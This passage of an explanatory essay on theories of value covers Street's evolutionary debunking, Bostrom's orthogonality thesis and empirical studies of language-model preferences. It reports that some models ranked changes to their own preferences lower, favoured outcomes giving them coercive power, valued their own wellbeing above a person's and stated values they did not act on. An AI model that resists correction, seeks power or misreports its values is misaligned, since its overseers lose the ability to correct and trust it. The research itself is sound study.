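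Street's view has its own difficulty when a person's judgements conflict or change. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain except on future Tuesdays, and who would schedule an agonising operation for next Tuesday to avoid slight discomfort on another day. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains Street's point that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later stages are effectively at war. Each stage has a standpoint, and Street's definition doesn't determine which one counts. The definition works best for someone whose judgements mostly agree, and the smoker's may not.

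On this view, any creature that makes judgements about reasons can have values, as Kosoy also holds, but which values it has is contingent. In a passage Guardo quotes, Street attributes the overlap between human beings' reasons to "a shared human nature".

Street does claim one universal result, that every agent who judges what there is reason to do is committed to constructivism. Guardo thinks this conflicts with her view that reasons for belief also depend on the believer's standpoint. He imagines Shannon, who usually follows the evidence but holds that she shouldn't draw a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. Street's case for constructivism relies on a sceptical conclusion that would severely depress Shannon, so it gives her no reason to accept constructivism. Guardo adds that actual realists accept the standards Street relies on, so her argument may still work against everyone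 it needs to persuade.

### Intelligence and final goals

Nick Bostrom makes a similar claim about artificial agents, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent AI might want only to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions, such as very simple minds, which couldn't hold very complicated goals.

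Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so his thesis doesn't require Hume to be right about reasons. Even if Parfit's man is irrational to ignore future Tuesdays, he could still be brilliant at arranging his operations. If Gewirth's argument works, the paperclip maker contradicts itself when it denies people their rights, but it may go on making paperclips. To refute Bostrom, a Kantian would have to show that sufficient skill at planning brings moral reasoning with it, and that this reasoning would control what the agent does. Kant saw the second difficulty in the human case. According to *How We Can Be Free*, he had no doubt that the categorical imperative is a principle of practical reason, but wondered how pure reason could motivate us.

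Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, not which goals developers are likely to produce or whether an AI trained on human writing would end up with values like ours.

### Street's evolutionary argument

Realists offer another way to avoid relying on anyone's psychology, which is that values could be facts that any mind might discover. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that evolution makes this very hard to believe. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, such as their own survival, their children and returning favours. Had we evolved more like lions, men might feel that they should kill another man's children, and women might not hold it against them. A realist has to explain how evolution's influence on our values relates to the independent truths about value.

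If there is no relation, our values are probably mostly wrong. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. She argues that reflection can't correct our values, because we can only test some value judgements against others, and the same forces shaped them all.

If evolution's influence on our values is related to independent truths about value, the realist has to claim that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths. Street thinks it is simpler and better to say that parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. Noticing a predator helps an animal survive because the predator might eat it, but an independent fact about value can't harm an animal that fails to notice it. Street's explanation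 also covers the tendency to favour one's own group, which many people now think is a mistake and which an ability to recognise moral truth would not explain.

Street avoids the dilemma by explaining value in terms of our attitudes. On her view, evolution gave us our starting attitudes, and what is valuable for us depends on which of them survive reflection. Breaking a bone, for example, is bad because we evolved to regard it as bad and still do when we check that judgement against our other values.

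She calls her evolutionary claims speculative, but most of her argument would still hold if their details were wrong. Any good causal explanation of our values, such as a cultural one, would raise the same problem if it didn't refer to independent truths.

### The realist reply

*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the claim that evolution tracked moral truth. More often, realists say that Street sets an impossible standard. *Moral lottery* (2011) quotes Parfit's complaint that she asks them to show, without assuming that any beliefs about value are true, that evolution led us to true ones. We can't show that our eyes are reliable without relying on our senses, either. If we may assume that survival and freedom from pain are good, we can explain why evolution pushed us roughly towards the truth, since it made us care about both.

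Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that a realist can accept the dilemma whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they are, evolution gave us a good starting point, and if they aren't, our values are badly wrong and scepticism is correct.

Street replies that if a drug made someone enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, they would hardly have a reason to stop the sensation itself, though they might still have reasons to let the leg heal, such as wanting to walk. If "pain" just means a sensation that the person dislikes, its badness depends partly on their attitude.

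The realist reply shows that Street hasn't refuted realism, since everyone has to start from some beliefs. But a species of coherent Caligulas could make the same reply. They could assume that torture is good, observe that evolution made them enjoy it, and conclude that evolution led them to the truth. *Moral lottery* suggests judging aliens by whether they are altruistic or enjoy gratuitous torture, and admits that this method won't persuade anyone who doubts our own reliability. So realism may be true of all minds without giving them any neutral way to find out which of them is right.

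### Choosing an AI's values under this doubt

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what developers should do if arguments like Street's might be right. They compare an evolved value to a belief caused by a pill. If you learn that a pill made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, the belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An engineer who thought all her values were like this could hardly give them to an AI. Telling the AI to follow "whatever moral theory is true" wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement.

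Arguments against particular values are more plausible and have more specific consequences. If people dismiss the interests of digital minds only because their ancestors had no chance to cooperate with such minds, developers may have less reason to exclude those interests. Defining the target as human preferences doesn't avoid the issue, since people may want an AI to consider the best evidence about their values. Constructivism doesn't avoid it either. If someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up that belief on learning how it evolved, a simple constructivist view counts the evolutionary evidence against it.

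An AI could also encounter these arguments after training and change its values in response. Dale and Saad think that hiding the arguments from a capable AI would probably fail. Training it to accept some of them is also risky, because an AI that learns to reject prejudice against other species because it is a product of tribalism might go on to reject special concern for friends and family.

They conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because responding wrongly to such an argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. The advice is sensible if the AI starts with tolerable values and people can correct it later. It gives less protection if the sceptical argument is right and the starting values are deeply mistaken.

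Their own proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. In a toy version, developers give three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories and show them fabricated evidence that people believe premature death is bad for evolutionary reasons unconnected to moral truth. The copies then vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the vote must be unanimous, one vote against prevents the killing.

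The design relies on the members making different mistakes, but three copies of one model may share many of them, even when told to defend different theories. It also relies on inaction being safe, which Dale and Saad acknowledge it isn't in combat or on a motorway. They leave the question of how well a parliament would work to experiments.

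## Measuring the values of language models

Dale and Saad would tell each copy of GPT-4 which moral theory to defend, but other researchers have tried to find out what language models prefer before anyone assigns them a view. This work also tests theories of value, because a theory that holds for any possible mind should apply to a language model, which has no body, childhood or evolved drives. These researchers mostly use "prefer" to mean "tend to choose", and leave open whether a model feels anything.

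### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied expected utility theory to 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. Each question presented two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

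They then fitted utilities to these choices with a formula based on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a horse has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.36, and a coffee mug has a mean of −0.3 and a variance of 0.64. The fraction is then 0.8 / 1, and the model should choose the horse about 79% of the time. Like noisy rationality, the formula allows for inconsistent choices, but it gives each outcome its own amount of noise.

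The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to about 9,000 of them and used the results to predict choices between other pairs. They correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices and 50.3% of those made by a program that answered at random.

The descriptions of the outcomes are fixed in advance, so a utility function can't fit every behaviour, and it didn't fit the random program's. But a spreadsheet that listed a score for each of the 500 outcomes would pass the test perfectly, so a system can pass without having values.

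More capable models were more consistent. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The table shows how several measures changed with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on new pairs | 0.76 |
| Gap between a gamble's utility and its expected utility | −0.87 |
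| Choosing the highest-utility outcome in open questions | 0.87 |
| Acceptance of future changes to its preferences | −0.64 |
| Preference for outcomes that give it coercive power | −0.64 |

One open question was which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fourth row is based on outcomes in which the model's own preferences have reversed. Larger models ranked big reversals lower, but Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that models resist being changed.

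### The price of a life

In the most widely discussed results, GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny having such preferences.

To calculate these rates, Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes that involved different numbers of people, and fitted a curve for each group:

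U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of people saved. Suppose a is 1 for both Americans and Japanese people, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese people. Saving ten Americans adds ln(10), or 2.3, so it has the same utility as saving one Japanese person. If a were only 0.5, the same gap in b would give a rate of about 100 to 1. The less a model responds to numbers, the more a small difference between groups affects the exchange rate, so a startling rate can come from a model that mostly ignores how many people are involved.

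The wording of the question also matters. A reader who reran the experiment with the released code got a rate of 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life. When he rewrote each option to also describe the deaths of the people in the other option, the rate fell to 1.7, and the rate for Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4. He suggested that the models had treated the original options as news. News that a Nigerian with malaria has recovered is good, but the same news about someone in the United States is more ambiguous, because malaria is rare there and the case could signal an outbreak.

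The paper's first author replied that the team had meant each option as a piece of news, to be compared with what the model already assumes about the world, and that the new wording described different states of the world. He added that letting a model reason before it answers brings the rates much closer to one to one, and he agreed that the models have no single utility function. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it weakens the claim about lives, because exchange rates between pieces of news don't show whom a model would save.

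### Always answering "A"

The order of the options also affects models' choices. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, which made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

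These results show that a bias towards "A" can coexist with real preferences, but they don't show that the model is indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between a car and $3,000 should take the money at $3,100. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500, it would look more like Thornley's person choosing between law and music, who has a gap in their preferences. It could also have a weak preference that the bias towards "A" outweighs. A forced choice can't distinguish these explanations, because the model can't answer "neither" or "I can't compare them". The three sums in the example are also too far apart to distinguish them.

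### Better versions of the same outcome

In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting utilities to a fixed list is too easy a test. Except in unusual cases, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. For a peace agreement, the versions might run from a vague promise of talks to a lasting peace. They compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved.

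Models passed 59.5% of the time on average. The table compares several models with and without reasoning (working through a problem before answering).

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

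Consistency didn't rise steadily with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models much more consistent but made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Misunderstanding can't explain most of the failures, because models chose the better version about 97% of the time when choosing directly between two versions of the same outcome.

These results conflict with *Utility Engineering* less than they seem to. To pass, a model has to get six steps in a row right. The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's choices about 92% of the time. If each step had an independent 92% chance of being in order, all six would be in order 61% of the time (0.92⁶). A model with mostly orderly preferences can therefore still fail often.

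The test is also too lenient on models that reject every version of an outcome. Such a model passes because its chance of choosing the outcome never falls. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6 responded unusually little to the improvements, which may partly explain its high score.

Models did worst on outcomes about religion and personal freedom, where they passed about 40% of the time, and best on those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote their training data. If so, inconsistency isn't always a failure to learn human values, because a model that learned from many people would also learn their disagreements.

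### Does training explain the consistency?

Smart and colleagues ask why anyone should be surprised that models follow utility theory when developers train them on its axioms. *Utility Engineering* partly answers this by distinguishing the scores RLHF gives to text from a chatbot's own preferences about the world. For example, raters who choose the more helpful of two emails don't teach a chatbot whether to prefer a kayak or a carbon tax.

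Ajayi and colleagues tested a version of GLM-4.5 that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. It passed 10.1% of the comparisons, against 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. Even so, it tended to choose the better versions more often, and this tendency was statistically significant for 99% of the outcomes. Human writing may therefore give a model a rough sense of better and worse, and later training may make its choices more orderly. The two models' results aren't fully comparable, because the researchers inferred the early version's choices from the probabilities it gave each answer, and such a model has had little practice at answering questions.

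Even if Smart and colleagues are right about the cause, the preferences could be real. Evolution and upbringing gave people their preferences, and nobody concludes from this that people have none. The objection is stronger against the broader inference that intelligent minds in general come to maximise utility, because models trained to earn high scores are poor evidence for it.

### Choosing tasks and then doing them

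When a chatbot answers a question about a hypothetical museum fire, no real painting is at stake. Language models act by producing text, so the first author of *Utility Engineering* is partly right to argue that what they say is effectively what they do. But a model may behave differently when it is running someone's software than when it is answering a quiz.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to do the tasks they picked, which made the choice matter slightly more. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. When tedious and creative tasks had the same length of output, most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference.

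In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and also avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations. Nearly all preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers had designed to produce the kind of text that models write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues point out that training doesn't obviously explain these results, since developers reward models for doing tedious work and answering real questions. But the word "leisure" may wrongly imply that models find other work a burden. A model that often writes about memory or silence may choose questions on those subjects just because it is likely to produce such text.

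Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. The correlation was −0.67 for the questions, and −0.60 after excluding models with a strong bias towards the first or second option. For a set of professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because preferences that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but part of the trend may come from better models learning to ignore the order, which is a much smaller achievement than forming values.

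Fitted utilities can also predict a model's answers without motivating it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.5, predicted 94.4% of new choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. According to Wang and colleagues, the same work found no reliable effect from using the models' preferences to get stronger performance from them. If a person claimed to want something badly but wouldn't work harder for it, we would doubt the claim. But the models may not have treated the incentives as real, so the result is weaker evidence against their having preferences than it would be for a person.

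Economists have long had to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies their methods to language models. It combines ten established choice tests with five new ones, and estimates preferences and decision errors together. In some tests, models divide money between themselves and others, and in one they can pay to retire European emission permits. The approach still needs an assumption about which choices are errors, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for humans.

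### A questionnaire designed for people

Researchers can give models a test of human values instead of starting from a theory that applies to any agent. The most common choice is based on the work of psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He started from three requirements of human life: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. He derived a list of basic values from these requirements, then tested and revised it with surveys. In the version he published in 1992, people in 20 countries rated 56 specific values, such as wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from −1, for values they opposed, to 7, for values of supreme importance.

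Schwartz then made maps on which two values are close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. The values fell into ten groups, arranged roughly in a circle:

| Part of the circle | Basic values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
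| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism |

Neighbouring values are compatible, and opposite ones tend to conflict. Someone who cares a great deal about power usually gives less weight to universalism, which covers concern for all people and for nature. Researchers have since found similar patterns in dozens of countries, so the theory is well supported for people. But it assumes that whoever holds the values has a body and belongs to a group. In a later questionnaire, for example, respondents rate how similar they are to a person who tries hard to avoid getting sick. A chatbot can answer, but it has no body, so it is hard to say what its answer would describe.

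A single set of answers from one model can't show whether models share the circle, because the circle describes differences among many people. In 2024, Naama Rozen and colleagues therefore collected many sets of answers under different prompts. The results depended heavily on the prompt, and agreement with human data was strong when they told the model to answer as someone who holds a particular value. This shows that the model has learned which values go together in people, but not that its own values have the same structure.

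Questionnaires about culture have similar problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind these questionnaires: that a model's agreement with a culture is a property of the model and not of the test, that agreement on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. The results counted against all three. For example, answers changed with the format of the questions, and prompts had erratic effects.

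Models' answers to values questionnaires are also poor guides to what they do. In 2025, Hua Shen and colleagues compared the values models stated with the actions they chose, using Schwartz's 56 values in scenarios from 12 countries, and found a substantial gap. According to Wang and colleagues, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that different models state almost identical values, agreeing far more than people do, but often behave quite differently from what they state. An AI developer therefore can't use a questionnaire to check how a model will behave. But the gap doesn't prove that a model has no values, since people also fail to act on values they claim to hold.

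### Stability across conversations

A model's parameters usually don't change while people use it, which might help keep its values stable, but the text of each conversation can change what the model chooses. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions inside long records of software repairs and found that the utilities barely changed. The rankings were also similar across seven languages and after changes to spelling, punctuation and the labels of the options.

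These checks are useful, but a record of software repairs contains no arguments about what matters and no user who wants agreement. Grgur Kovač and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024. They gave 21 models Schwartz's questionnaire after simulated conversations on various topics. When the models played characters, the characters who scored highest on a value after one conversation often didn't after another, and this happened more as the conversations got longer. The models are old now, and newer ones may keep to a character better.

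Developers can also change a model's preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on choices made by a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. People's values can change too, but rarely because someone else has rewritten them. How stable a model's values are therefore depends partly on its owner's decisions.

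### Unity across characters

The strongest evidence against a model having a single set of values comes from asking it to play different people. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each one's answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same parameters can thus produce several rankings, each of which may be fairly consistent.

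Models can portray only a limited range of characters. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models portrayed the cultures of different countries on six dimensions. The portrayals clustered near the middle of almost every dimension and were very different from the data on real people. A model may portray a famous senator's opinions much more accurately than the differences between Norwegians and Nigerians.

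This disunity differs from the smoker's because a model's characters can mostly take turns, while the smoker's competing parts share one body. We could say the values belong to the character rather than the network, in which case *Utility Engineering* mainly measured the default assistant. That character does seem to have its own habits. When Wang and colleagues let 20 models write about anything, a labelling program classed 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative. But if values belong to the character, an instruction to play someone else replaces them without changing the network. An engineer who wants a safe system then has to know which character will appear and what its values are.

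### A concept for very different minds

Worley thinks values have a universal structure, and he objects to starting from human beings. He argues that if researchers study only human values, and not the broader category that humans share with AI, they may end up with a better model of people without better understanding how a very alien mind would reason about values. He has proposed the term "axias" for the more general concept. The questionnaire item about avoiding illness illustrates his worry, because it gives a model a score for something the model may be unable to have.

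One reply is that language models aren't very alien, because they learned from human writing. Some evidence supports this. As models became more capable, their utilities became more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Larger models also discounted delayed payments more like people do, with a hyperbolic curve, and GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums months later fit such a curve closely.

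But a model that has read about impatient people can reproduce their choices without being impatient. It has no expenses and doesn't experience the wait for a later payment. People also disagree with one another far more than models do, so similarity among models doesn't show that they are similar to people. And unlike any person, a model can answer as Sanders in one conversation and as Trump in the next, with no memory carried between them.

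The reply therefore supports using human psychology to predict what models write, but gives less reason to assume that the same psychology explains why they write it. The reply also depends on how developers train their models. Worley's objection would apply more strongly to a system that learned mainly by trial and error in simulated worlds, because it would have less human writing to imitate.
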